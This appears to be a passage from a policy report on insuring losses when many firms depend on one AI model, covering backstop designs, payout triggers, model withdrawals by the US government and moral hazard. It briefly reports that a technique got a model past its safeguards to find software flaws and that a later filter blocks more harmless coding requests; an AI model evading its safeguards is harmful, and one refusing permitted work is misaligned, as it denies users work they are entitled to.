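The three-tier plan oddly assigns the industry pool recurring losses of moderate size, which ordinary insurers handle best because they can learn from past claims. A pool of competitors is more useful for rare losses that no single insurer wants to cover, which is how the nuclear industry uses its pool.

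A larger problem is that compulsory liability insurance covers only what developers owe. Under standard contracts, they would owe the 3,000 firms in the example at most $180m. The first tier would probably cover all of that, so the state would pay nothing while the firms, their insurers and their creditors lost more than $29bn. Stetler's plan would work much better for victims outside those contracts, such as a hospital attacked with the help of an AI system, or alongside a law that limited the contracts' liability caps.

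Stetler also expects insurers to make good safety practice a condition of cover. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, are sceptical that insurers regulate well. According to CSIS, they want regulators to require standard reports of AI incidents rather than wait for insurers to collect the data. The plan could still work, because a state that reinsures developers could set the safety conditions itself, but it would have to employ people who understand the models.

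The CSIS plan takes its figures from Trout and colleagues and its layered structure from the Price-Anderson Act, although that law commits Congress only to consider paying for losses above the industry's share. With a $500m first layer and a $20bn pool, the state would start paying once losses passed $20.5bn, and would cover $9.5bn of the hypothetical $30bn loss. If the pool were $30bn, the state would pay nothing.

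The strongest critics of a backstop are Abraham and Sharkey, who expect the private market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS overstates its case when it answers that, if they are right, the backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing". Even if the state never paid, insurers and developers would take the guarantee into account when they set prices and decided how much capital to hold. CSIS argues more convincingly that the state should pay only after the industry does, because the industry then has its own money at stake.

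The same paper recommends licensed private bodies that would check AI systems against measurable standards, but it treats them as a separate reform. The nonprofit Fathom developed that idea and sponsored the paper. Requiring such a check for federal cover would give the state more in return for its backing, but it would exclude firms with unchecked systems, including many small deployers.

Under China's guidelines, insurers are meant to be "an economic shock absorber and social stabilizer" and to speed up the use of new technology. The guidelines also call for a coordinated national system of risk reserves, with pilots around Beijing, around Shanghai and in the cities near Hong Kong. The state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China already sells generative AI insurance that covers claims over intellectual property, people's likenesses and reputations. Premiums for technology insurance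 reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole insurance industry.

Those figures show that the state can expand insurance quickly when it controls a large insurer, but not that the cover would survive a shared failure. The product on sale pays for content disputes, not for a week-long model outage or a biased hiring tool. CSIS admires China's decisiveness but says the United States would not want its conditions, which include capital controls and limited litigation. State control also hides the cost, because if the company sells AI cover too cheaply, the public bears the loss as its owner without any vote on a backstop.

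### Before or after the first large loss

CSIS recommends setting up the incident database first and the backstop last. Without records of past failures, it argues, Congress can't know which losses are uninsurable or where the state should start paying. Each state's insurance regulator sees only the exclusions filed in that state, and CSIS says nobody has yet compiled a national overview of what firms can't insure.

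There are other reasons to wait. Private insurers began to sell explicit AI cover in the past two years without federal help, and an early guarantee might stop them from finding out how much risk they can carry. Developers would also have less reason to set up a pool if the government had already agreed to pay. And a scheme designed before any large failure may insure against the wrong kind, as Pool Re did when it paid only if buildings were damaged.

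The case for acting early rests largely on what happened after the September 11 attacks. Congress took fourteen months to pass the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, and for most of 2002 insurers offered little terrorism cover. The Congressional Research Service reports that some observers argued the gap harmed parts of the economy, while others found the evidence inconclusive. A similar gap in cover for AI failures might do more harm, because a builder can postpone a tower for a year more easily than a hospital group can stop using the software that runs its admissions.

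Waiting until after a loss also doesn't guarantee that the government will create a scheme. The pandemic plans of 2020 all came after the damage had begun and would have helped only in the next pandemic. Congress paid for the Paycheck Protection Program instead, and interest in a permanent scheme faded. The government handled the 2023 bank failures better because the law already let it act within days and charge the industry later.

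The CSIS proposal to "prepare" and "stage" a backstop could mean that Congress passes a law now that takes effect when the data is good enough, or that it keeps a draft ready to pass after a disaster. Only a law passed now would help if a model failed next year. A draft would still save some time, but lawmakers would renegotiate its numbers once they knew which firms and states had lost money.

Passing a limited law early looks better than either waiting or copying the terrorism programme. The state could cover only losses above a high threshold, so that misjudging ordinary losses wouldn't cost taxpayers anything, and it could charge for the cover, as Britain does. In the invented example, covering the $9.5bn above an industry pool would cost the state an average of $95m a year. Charging twice that would come to $19,000 a year for each of the 10,000 firms. The state could also require insurers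 that want the guarantee to report which models their customers use, which would supply the data that CSIS wants to collect first.

The hardest part of a government backstop would be ending it. Congress created the terrorism insurance programme in 2002 for three years, extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and is now close to extending it until its thirty-second year.

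## Defining the event that makes a scheme pay

A pool or a backstop pays only after someone establishes that an event it covers has happened. The wording of that condition, called the trigger, affects who gets money as much as the size of the fund does.

Suppose a pool of deployers buys cover through a catastrophe bond that pays if a provider's service is down for more than 12 hours in a row. The pool splits the money equally among the 3,000 members that use the provider, so each gets $100,000. The online retailer, which loses $0.5m of income a day without the model, gets the same amount as a rival of the same size with a working fallback.

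| What fails | Retailer's loss | Rival's loss | The bond pays each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The service is down for 11 hours | $229,000 | $10,000 | 0 |
| The service is down for 13 hours | $271,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| A faulty update gives wrong answers for 30 days | $900,000 | $900,000 | 0 |

In the last row, the updated model makes both firms' customer-service assistants promise refunds that customers aren't owed, which costs each firm $30,000 a day. The rival's fallback doesn't help because nothing triggers the switch to it. The bond pays neither firm for this failure, the one that costs them most, yet it pays the rival ten times its loss for a long outage.

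### Three ways to trigger a payment

A scheme can pay when a firm proves its loss, when a measured index passes a set level, or when an official declares that an event has occurred.

| | Proven loss | Measured index | Official declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Months, or years if the parties go to court | Days or weeks | As long as the official takes, unless the law sets a deadline |
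| Cost of proof | High for every claimant | Low | Low for the event, but firms usually still have to prove their losses |
| Basis risk | Low | High | Low for each firm, but a real disaster may never qualify |

Proving a loss is worth the cost when the claim is large. If an accountant charges $30,000 to document a firm's lost sales, the fee is 0.3% of a $10m claim but three times a claim of $10,000, roughly the average loss in the 2025 AWS outage. A scheme that pays according to an index suits small, numerous losses much better.

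The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, show that a payout tied to an index can come late or not at all. They paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because the terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. For Covid-19 they paid about $196m in April 2020, a month after the World Health Organization declared it a pandemic.

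An outage index also needs a definition of "down". The AWS outage had a short severe phase and a longer patchy one, so its length depends on how many failed requests count as an outage. An independent party should measure outages, since a provider that owes money after 12 hours has a reason to record a shorter one. An index could detect some faulty updates too, if a laboratory ran a fixed set of tasks through each model every day and the scheme paid when the error rate stayed at double its usual level for a week. The tasks would have to stay secret, or providers would train on them.

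Combining two triggers removes much of the basis risk. After the 13-hour outage, the pool could treat the $100,000 as an advance. The retailer would later prove its $271,000 loss and collect another $171,000, while the rival would return $90,000. Some firms would fail before repaying anything, but the others would have cash in the week they needed it. The pool would still bear the risk that the bond's index missed the event.

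### One event or several

Insurance contracts usually apply a retention and a limit to each event, so whether anyone pays can depend on how many events the losses count as. Suppose a faulty update costs the customers of each of three cloud resellers a total of $400m, and a reinsurer has promised to pay up to $1bn per event above a retention of $500m. The reinsurer pays $700m if the contract treats the combined $1.2bn loss as one event, but nothing if it treats it as three, because each loss is then below the retention.

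If each reseller loses $2bn, the interests reverse, because the payout would be $1bn for one event and $3bn for three. Neither side can know in advance which reading it will prefer, so both have good reason to settle the question before a loss.

After the 2001 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued to its insurers that the two planes were two events, which would have doubled a limit of about $3.5bn. In 2004 juries found one event for some insurers and two for others, because the insurers had agreed to different policy wordings.

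A drafter can count events by provider, by model or by cause. Counting by provider is simple, but it treats an outage in March and an unrelated bias claim in June as one event. Counting by model requires defining what a model is, which is difficult. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and customers buy Fable 5 from Anthropic or through three big clouds. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so a firm can receive a wrong answer from a model it never chose. Counting by cause fits the losses best, and it works if the contract treats all copies and resold versions of one underlying model as the same model.

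A scheme needs a separate rule for hidden errors. Suppose the invented staffing agency owes $100,000 to each of 100 rejected applicants, and its policy has a $100,000 retention per claim. If the policy treats the applicants as 100 claims, the insurer pays nothing. If a batch clause combines them into one claim because they have the same cause, the insurer pays $9.9m.

### How long to keep counting

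Reinsurance contracts for natural disasters usually contain an hours clause, which counts losses within a fixed period as one event. The period is often 72 hours for a windstorm and 168 hours for a flood, but a withdrawn model can stay unavailable for much longer. Suppose a withdrawal costs an insurer's customers $20m a day for 19 days, and the reinsurer pays losses above a retention of $50m per event. If the whole withdrawal counts as one event, the reinsurer pays $330m of the $380m loss. A 72-hour clause splits the loss into six events of $60m and one of $20m, so the reinsurer pays $10m for each of the first six and nothing for the last, a total of $60m.

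ChatGPT failed on 19 July 2026 and again six days later. A clause that groups all losses within 168 hours into one event would combine the two outages even if they had unrelated causes, while a 72-hour clause would separate them even if they had the same cause.

The period should therefore depend on the type of failure. For outages, 72 hours from the first failed request is reasonable, extended for as long as the same fault continues. For a withdrawal, the period could run until a typical customer has had time to switch to another model. For hidden errors, the scheme could count every loss from decisions the faulty version made while it was in service, regardless of when the lawsuits are filed.

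### Merck and the war exclusion

In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and disabled about 40,000 computers at the drug maker Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4bn under property policies that also covered destroyed data and software. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and several governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack.

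A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion required some kind of military action. The remaining insurers settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was to hear the case. Merck could survive the wait of six and a half years, but even six months would be too long for the staffing agency.

The dispute in the case was about who had attacked the computers and why, which is often the slowest thing to establish. Nobody seriously doubted that the computers had stopped working. Lloyd's later told its insurers to exclude the worst state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. That makes the exclusion clearer, but someone still has to decide whether a state was behind an attack. For a shared-model failure, payment should depend on what stopped working, and the scheme can pursue the attacker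 afterwards.

### The certification that never came

The American terrorism programme is designed to pay only for acts with a particular motive. Under the statute reprinted in the House Committee on Financial Services' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), the Treasury Secretary must certify, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, that somebody acted to coerce the public or the US government. The insured losses must exceed $5m. The Secretary can't delegate the decision, and no court can review it.

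No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an event. When two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, the Treasury didn't certify the attack, and it had no deadline for announcing that it wouldn't. Insured property and casualty losses seem to have been below $5m, in which case the Secretary had no power to certify. But policyholders couldn't be sure of that in the first weeks, because no one can tell whether losses have reached a minimum until insurers have counted the claims.

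A claimant can even benefit when an attack is not certified. If a firm declined terrorism cover and its ordinary policy excludes only certified terrorism, that policy still pays for an uncertified bombing. The certification decision can therefore shift losses between insurers, or back to the victims.

The bill that the House passed in June 2026 would set deadlines. According to the text in the Congressional Record, the Treasury must:

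- publish a notice within 30 days of starting a review, which existing regulations already require;
- finish within 90 days of the notice, or extend the review up to 365 days after the damage if it lacks information;
- explain in its regular report on the programme why it did not certify an act that it had reviewed.

If the deadline passes without a certificate, the act can never qualify. The committee's version had a firm 90-day limit, which the House loosened at the Treasury's request, according to APPA, the association of publicly owned electricity companies. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to start a review, so a Secretary who wants to avoid the question still can.

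The Senate's bill does not change the certification rules, as Snape (2026) notes in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*. If it becomes law unchanged, the Treasury will still have no deadline for deciding whether to certify an event.

Even the House's deadlines are too slow for a retailer that has to meet a payroll on Friday. An AI scheme that uses a declaration should require it only for the state's layer, where the money is due later. If the official doesn't decide within, say, 14 days, the scheme should treat that as approval and start paying recoverable advances. Under the House bill, silence counts as a refusal, which makes delay the easiest choice for an official who fears criticism.

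Private markets have a faster process. When a borrower may have defaulted, a committee of banks and investors decides, often within days, whether credit default swaps (contracts that insure lenders against default) must pay out. Its members may hold those contracts themselves, so an AI scheme would need a panel with no money at stake.

### Did the model cause the loss?

A shared-model scheme should pay for losses caused by the model's faults and leave deployers to bear losses caused by their own. These are hard to separate because, as Leung and colleagues note, a single AI loss has several possible causes, including the model's output, a malicious prompt, a compromised tool and a person's decision to rely on the system. If the staffing agency set its cut-off score too high, it would have rejected good applicants even with a perfect model.

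One way to test how much of a loss came from a model update is to have a neutral laboratory run a deployer's old invoices through the versions from before and after the update. Suppose the old version gets 5 of 1,000 invoices wrong and the new one gets 30. The update then accounts for 25 of every 30 errors, and if wrong invoices cost the firm $600,000, the scheme would count $500,000 as the model's share. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the laboratory would have to repeat the test. It should also check a group of firms that stayed on the old version.

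If hundreds of unrelated firms see errors jump on the day of a model update, the scheme could presume that the model was at fault and let the provider try to prove otherwise. That would spare small firms the cost of hiring an expert to prove the cause. But the scheme would also pay a few firms whose own software happened to break that week.

Replaying requires the old model and the old inputs, and both can disappear. Providers retire models, and Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 require it to keep customers' data for only 30 days, but an applicant rejected in 2026 may sue in 2029. A scheme that covers hidden errors would have to make providers store retired versions and make deployers keep their inputs for as long as claims can arrive. That storage is expensive and creates a privacy risk.

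Lawsuits that arrive over a decade also make it hard to close the scheme's accounts. The scheme needs a cut-off for claims before it can return unused money to its members, but a ten-year cut-off would turn away some people who discover their injury late. A cut-off is more acceptable if the scheme reserves part of its fund for late claims, as American nuclear law requires.

### When a government withdraws the model

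The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, and each action would have tested a trigger in a different way.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Anthropic's other models kept running.

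Most obvious wordings would have failed an American firm that used Fable 5.

| Invented trigger wording | Would the firm have qualified? |
| --- | --- |
| The provider's service is unavailable | No, because the other models still worked |
| A government order prohibits the customer's use | No, because the order covered only foreign nationals |
| A published order removes the model | Not on the day, because the order was a private letter |
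| A lawful order removes the model | Perhaps, after a court case |
| The provider withdraws a named model in order to comply with a government demand | Yes, on the first evening |

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review, which describes it as unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). A deployer shouldn't have to wait for lawyers to settle such questions before it gets help with a model that is already unavailable.

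Deciding when the event ended is just as hard. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, but customers of the three clouds had to wait longer. It now has a stricter filter that blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

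A better end point is the day when a firm could reasonably have switched to a substitute. For many customers that was the first weekend, since Opus 4.8 was still available. But *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that affected companies may first have to check a replacement against their contracts, testing procedures and industry rules. It also advises them to record when access stopped and which model they used instead. Those records would be most of the evidence for a claim.

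The other action, the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, was narrower than it first sounded. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan in late February, he implied that nobody who worked with the military could do business with the company. Anthropic told commercial customers in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that their access was completely unaffected. After the formal letter arrived on 4 March, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

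That is Anthropic's reading, and Anthropic had the most to lose. *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), by the law firm Willkie, described the scope of Hegseth's order as disputed. Under Anthropic's reading, a contractor that stopped using Claude everywhere out of caution would have had a real but voluntary loss. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court, but a contractor has to decide which software to use long before a judge rules. A scheme should specify in advance whether it covers precautionary withdrawals, and for how many days.

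A government that withdraws a model shouldn't also decide whether the withdrawal triggers payment, because it would be judging its own action. It is less clear whether the government should pay the whole loss. Doing so would be fair to firms that did nothing wrong, but it could make officials hesitate to switch off a dangerous model.

### One weakness at several providers

The government issued the June order because a technique got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards. When Anthropic tested other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. If officials had applied the same standard to every provider, several might have withdrawn models in the same week.

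A trigger that counts events by provider would treat those withdrawals as separate events, each with its own retention. Counting by cause would combine them, but somebody has to prove the common cause. Proving it is fairly easy for an attack, because an investigator can try the same malicious text on each model, but close to impossible for errors that come from similar training data.

The scheme could instead count failures at two or more providers within 72 hours as one event, whatever their causes. Unrelated failures would sometimes meet this definition. If each of five providers had a serious outage on average once every two years, at random times, two providers would fail within 72 hours of each other about once in 24 years. That is tolerable if the combined loss must also exceed the scheme's retention.

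### A checklist for a draft trigger

1. Apply the wording to an outage, a faulty update, an exploited weakness, a hidden error and a withdrawal. Does it pay for every failure that the scheme promises to cover?
2. Does it cover the same underlying model under every name and through every reseller, including models that take over blocked requests?
3. Work out the payment with the loss as one event and then as several. If the answers differ a lot, does the wording say which is right?
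4. Is the period for adding up losses long enough for a withdrawal of several weeks, and does the wording say when the event ends?
5. Who measures or declares the event, and does that person gain or lose money by the answer?
6. What is the last possible date for a decision, and what happens if nobody decides?
7. Does a firm with a $10,000 loss have to spend more than that to prove it?
8. Can the scheme pay before anyone knows who caused the failure, or why?
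9. Will the logs and the old model version still exist when the last claim arrives?
10. Which firms would receive more than they lost, and how does the scheme get the money back?

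## Limiting moral hazard

Firms that can count on a scheme to cover their losses have less reason to prevent them. This moral hazard can arise without fraud or a deliberate choice to take more risk, as when a finance director cuts the backup model from next year's budget because the firm is insured. At least four parties can prevent a shared-model failure or limit its damage, and a scheme can weaken each one's incentive to do so.

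| Party | Care it can take | What weakens that care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Test updates and release them in stages | Its contracts cap what it owes, and the scheme compensates its customers |
| Deployer | Choose its model and keep a working fallback | Insurance, a pool or the state covers its losses |
| Insurer | Check how its clients use AI | Reinsurers or the state pay the largest claims |
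| State | Supervise providers, insurers and critical deployers | A levy repays its money, and early action is unpopular |

Even without a compensation scheme, the provider has little financial incentive to prevent failures. Suppose that spending an extra $50m a year on testing would halve the yearly chance of the hypothetical $30bn failure, from 1% to 0.5%. This would prevent an average of $150m of losses a year, but the provider would save less than $1m of that, because it would owe its customers at most $180m after such a failure. It would also be less likely to lose customers, but the testing would pay for itself only if the failure would cost the provider nearly $10bn in lost business. A scheme that compensated customers quickly might persuade more of them to stay, which would further weaken the provider's incentive to test.

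Insurers may be checking their policyholders less thoroughly than they think. According to Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey believed that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is at most suggestive. Trout explains that competition also discourages insurers from paying to make clients safer, because a rival that hasn't paid for the improvement can then win the client with a lower premium.

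Officials have their own reasons to wait. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) describe a bank supervisor who weighs the reputational harm, political harm and public expense of acting early against the harm of wider distress later. They cite earlier research in which supervisors delay to hide past mistakes or to avoid starting a panic. An agency that had praised a model's safety would be similarly tempted to delay when the first complaints arrived.

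### How much a deployer controls

Each firm controls which model it uses, how much work it hands over and whether its fallback works. Leung and colleagues leave this out when they conclude that moral hazard is a small obstacle here because deployers can't control the provider. In the earlier 13-hour outage, the online retailer lost $271,000, while its rival with a fallback lost $10,000.

The mistake probably comes from a criterion that combines two conditions, the absence of intentional acts and the absence of moral hazard. A deployer doesn't intend its provider to fail, but it can still neglect its fallback.

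Leung and colleagues come closer to recognising this when they compare ways of sharing the loss. They rate moral hazard as highest under a government backstop, which they say needs deductibles, retentions and rules against free-riding. They consider a second provider helpful only if its capacity is "real rather than nominal", and the deployer decides whether it is. They rate moral hazard as low for catastrophe bonds that pay according to an index, probably because these bonds pay a careful firm as much as a careless one, so the careful firm keeps whatever its fallback saves.

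That conflicts with the combined trigger in the previous section, which made the rival return $90,000 of its $100,000 advance because it had lost only $10,000. The repayment removed basis risk, but also the rival's reward for having a fallback. A scheme could let such firms keep part of what they would otherwise repay.

Some deployers have little control over the models they use. A dental clinic that doesn't know which model answers its phones can't arrange a replacement, so its software vendor should be required to arrange one.

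### Why firms gain by failing together

A healthy bank can buy one that fails, but when many fail at once there may be too few healthy buyers, and the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of the failed banks. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows that banks that expect this have a reason to take the same risks as one another, so that if they fail, they fail together.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, explain why a central bank rescues banks only when many are in trouble. Part of the harm from a rescue is the same whether it saves five banks or fifty, because cutting interest rates encourages bad investments across the economy and damages the central bank's credibility. The central bank will accept that harm only if enough banks need help. A bank that takes big risks alone therefore gets no rescue, and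 one that avoids them while the others take them earns less than they do. In the model, banks that can choose their risks make them as similar as possible.

The same logic applies to AI models. Suppose a firm can choose between two equally good models, each with a 2% chance per year of a failure that would cost the firm $40m, an average of $0.8m a year. One model is so popular that the government will cover 75% of its users' losses if it fails, but the government will cover none if the other fails. The firm can also pay $0.3m a year for a fallback that avoids 90% of the loss.

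| Average yearly cost, in $m | Firm | Government | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less popular model, no fallback | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Less popular model, with fallback | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Popular model, no fallback | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Popular model, with fallback | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

A firm without a fallback gains $0.6m a year by choosing the popular model. Without a rescue, a fallback would save the firm $0.72m a year, well over its price. With the rescue, it saves the firm only $0.18m, so the firm doesn't buy it. The firm's cheapest choice is therefore the popular model without a fallback, but the firm and the government together pay $0.42m a year more than they would if the firm had one. The fallback would still be worth its price to the firm if the government covered up to 58% of the loss.

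Each firm's best choice also depends on what the others do. Suppose that 1,000 such firms use the popular model, and the government steps in only if their combined losses exceed $10bn. If they all have fallbacks, a failure costs them $4bn in total and the government doesn't step in, so each firm is better off keeping its fallback. If none has a fallback, the failure costs them $40bn and the government steps in, so each is better off without one.

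Firms' incentives change when 167 of the 1,000 have no fallback, because their losses are then enough to trigger the rescue. Those 167 needn't be gambling on a rescue, since a sixth of the users might not know that they depend on the model. Farhi and Tirole point out that naive risk-takers make others more willing to take risks.

In Acharya and Yorulmazer's analysis, small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones because a large bank may be rescued even if it fails alone. Small deployers are in a similar position, since no government would rescue a single staffing agency.

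Breaking up large firms therefore doesn't help. Farhi and Tirole find no benefit from splitting banks in their model, and *Too Correlated to Fail* (2014), a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis paper, calls limits on bank size the wrong remedy, because officials rescue banks for fear of wider damage. Ten small hospital groups that rely on the same model would need rescuing as much as one big group. Spreading them across several models would help, as long as the models didn't share the same flaws.

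There is good evidence that governments behave as the theory predicts. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç (2011) studied bank failures in 21 emerging-market countries in the 1990s and found that governments were less likely to take over or close a failing bank when the banking system was weak. This held after they controlled for economic conditions, financial crises and whether a bank was too big to fail. The finding doesn't establish that the banks had herded in order to be rescued.

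The argument that firms herd deliberately is even weaker for AI. Firms choose popular models because the models work well and staff know them, and $0.6m a year may matter little compared with those advantages. The effect on fallbacks is more worrying, since a firm has little other reason to buy one.

### What happened when someone else paid

Trout cites a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky that compared the American terrorism programme, which charges insurers nothing in advance, with its counterparts in other rich countries. The study found evidence of moral hazard among insurers, though comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of the free guarantee from that of other differences. Trout also credits the terrorism and nuclear schemes with getting firms to buy more private insurance, so the schemes may have made firms less reliant on unplanned government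 help while also making insurers less careful.

Charity hazard is economists' term for the carelessness that comes from expecting government aid. It is hard to detect in disaster insurance because cautious people behave differently from the start. Studies from Germany and the United States found that people who bought more disaster insurance also tended to take more precautions, apparently because they worried more. We can infer little from these results about what would happen if a government gave everyone the same protection, including people who don't worry.

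Many people also ignore very unlikely losses. In a laboratory experiment that Trout cites, moral hazard was weaker for very unlikely losses than for more likely ones. A firm that treats a 2% risk as zero won't buy the fallback whether or not it expects a rescue. Withdrawing the rescue would then bankrupt more of these firms without making them more careful.

Insurance has sometimes made its customers safer. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still. In research on pollution, insurance sometimes seems to have made firms more careless about small, frequent pollution but more careful about disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

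Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and it disappointed people who had expected a lot from it. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to find ways to expand the market. They hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to firms that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, give several reasons why this mostly didn't happen:

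- Many attacks went unreported, and attackers changed their methods, so old data was a poor guide. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise.
- Insurers relied on questionnaires instead of testing. A firm could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second check on top of a password) and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts.
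- Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security earned no discount.
- Insurers sometimes avoided detailed records of an incident, because people suing the client might obtain them.

The last of these is the most troubling for a scheme that has to find out why a model failed. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped firms pay for attacks and avoid liability but did little to strengthen their security. They base this on the history of the industry, not on a comparison of insured and uninsured firms, so it is better evidence that insurers failed to improve security than that they made it worse. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that insurers' nervousness in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes required it but say insurers struggled to ensure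 that clients kept it working.

Charging every client the same price can make low-risk clients subsidize riskier ones. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated 25,000 tasks carried out by AI agents for different kinds of customer. When the insurer charged one price per product, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The amounts depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the direction of the subsidy is plausible. Accurate prices only determine who pays for a loss, but stepping in before a risky action, for example with a human review, can prevent it. In the paper's second test, which used records of 1,000 real coding tasks, such interventions cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

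### When an insurer can act as a regulator

Trout tries to explain why insurers improve safety in some markets and not in others. Insurers can do more where firms were careless to begin with, for example because bankruptcy limits what the firms can lose. Insurers make the most effort when the policy is large, a loss could ruin them, and the law makes it clear who is liable. Insurers told Trout that policies above about $100m get disproportionate attention. Mutuals and specialist insurers do better than general ones, partly because members of a mutual watch one another.

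By these tests, insurers are well placed to supervise the few large providers but poorly placed to supervise thousands of small deployers. A $20,000 inspection makes sense for a $100m policy but not for a $1m one.

The nuclear industry's experience supports Trout's case. NEIL, the plant owners' mutual insurer, covers only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspections influence NEIL's premiums. The institute once got two top executives at a plant owner removed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. But sceptics reasonably object that another insurer was already covering American plants when Three Mile Island melted down.

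Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators directly require incident reports, audits and tests. Such rules are compatible with Trout's insurance mandate for developers, and their disagreement with Trout matters most for providers. For small deployers, neither side's evidence suggests that ordinary insurers will do much checking on their own.

### Remedies, and what each one costs

| Remedy | Whose care it protects | Main cost |
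| --- | --- | --- |
| Retention | Deployers and insurers | Small firms may fail before they reach the scheme's layer |
| Shared percentage | Deployers and insurers | Firms with the largest losses still bear large amounts |
| Premium that rises with concentration | Deployers, when they choose a model | It can push firms towards a worse model |
| Tested fallback as a condition of cover | Deployers | Tests disrupt work, and spare capacity costs money |
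| Liability kept on the provider | Providers | Models become more expensive |
| Audits | Providers, deployers and insurers | Fees, and the risk of box-ticking |
| Levy after the event | The industry as a whole | Careful firms may pay for careless ones |

The government can give firms more reason to buy a fallback by covering a smaller share of their losses. In the invented example, suppose it covers 50% of the loss instead of 75%. The fallback then saves the firm an average of $0.36m a year, so the firm buys it for $0.3m. The government's average cost falls from $0.6m a year to $0.04m. The firm's average cost, including the fallback, rises from $0.2m a year to $0.34m, and a firm that still has no fallback would lose $20m in a failure instead of $10m.

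A fixed retention is less effective here because the firm would have to bear the first $19m of its loss to make the fallback worth buying. A percentage share would do the same with the firm bearing about $17m of the $40m loss. The retention requires the firm to bear more because a firm with a fallback would pay all of its remaining $4m loss, whereas under a percentage share it would pay only part of it.

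Neither remedy works on owners with little to lose. If the owners' stake is only $10m, bankruptcy already protects them from most of a $40m loss. The fallback would save them just $0.12m a year, even if the government promised nothing. Retentions also come too late for hidden errors if the firm closes before the claims arrive.

**A premium that rises with concentration.** Suppose the scheme charges each user of the popular model $0.6m a year, the average cost of its rescue. A firm without a fallback then pays $0.8m a year with either model, so choosing the popular one saves it nothing. But a fallback still saves a user of the popular model only $0.18m. The scheme therefore also has to cut the charge to $0.06m for firms with a working fallback. This raises the saving to $0.72m, the full value of the fallback, so the firm buys it.

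The scheme would need to know which model each firm uses, and the pool's register of models could supply that information. It should also base the charge on expected losses instead of market share alone. A model may be popular because it fails less often, and a charge based only on market share could push firms toward a less reliable rival.

**Tested fallbacks.** Insurers can make tested fallbacks a condition of cover. This works even on managers who ignore small risks, because they can't get the policy otherwise. Trout and colleagues recommend chaos testing, which means deliberately breaking part of a system to see whether the rest still works. A deployer might switch off its main model for a few hours twice a year. That inconveniences customers, and passing the test when demand is low doesn't prove that the second provider could serve everyone at once. The condition should therefore also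 require reserved capacity, which adds to the $0.3m.

Keeping liability on the provider gives it a reason to prevent failures. If it owed $10bn of the hypothetical $30bn loss, the $50m of extra testing would pay for itself. The Institute for Law & AI argued in its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance without liability is unlikely to make AI companies bear the costs they cause. California's current AI safety law doesn't substitute for liability, because it focuses on reporting and limits financial penalties to $1m (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025).

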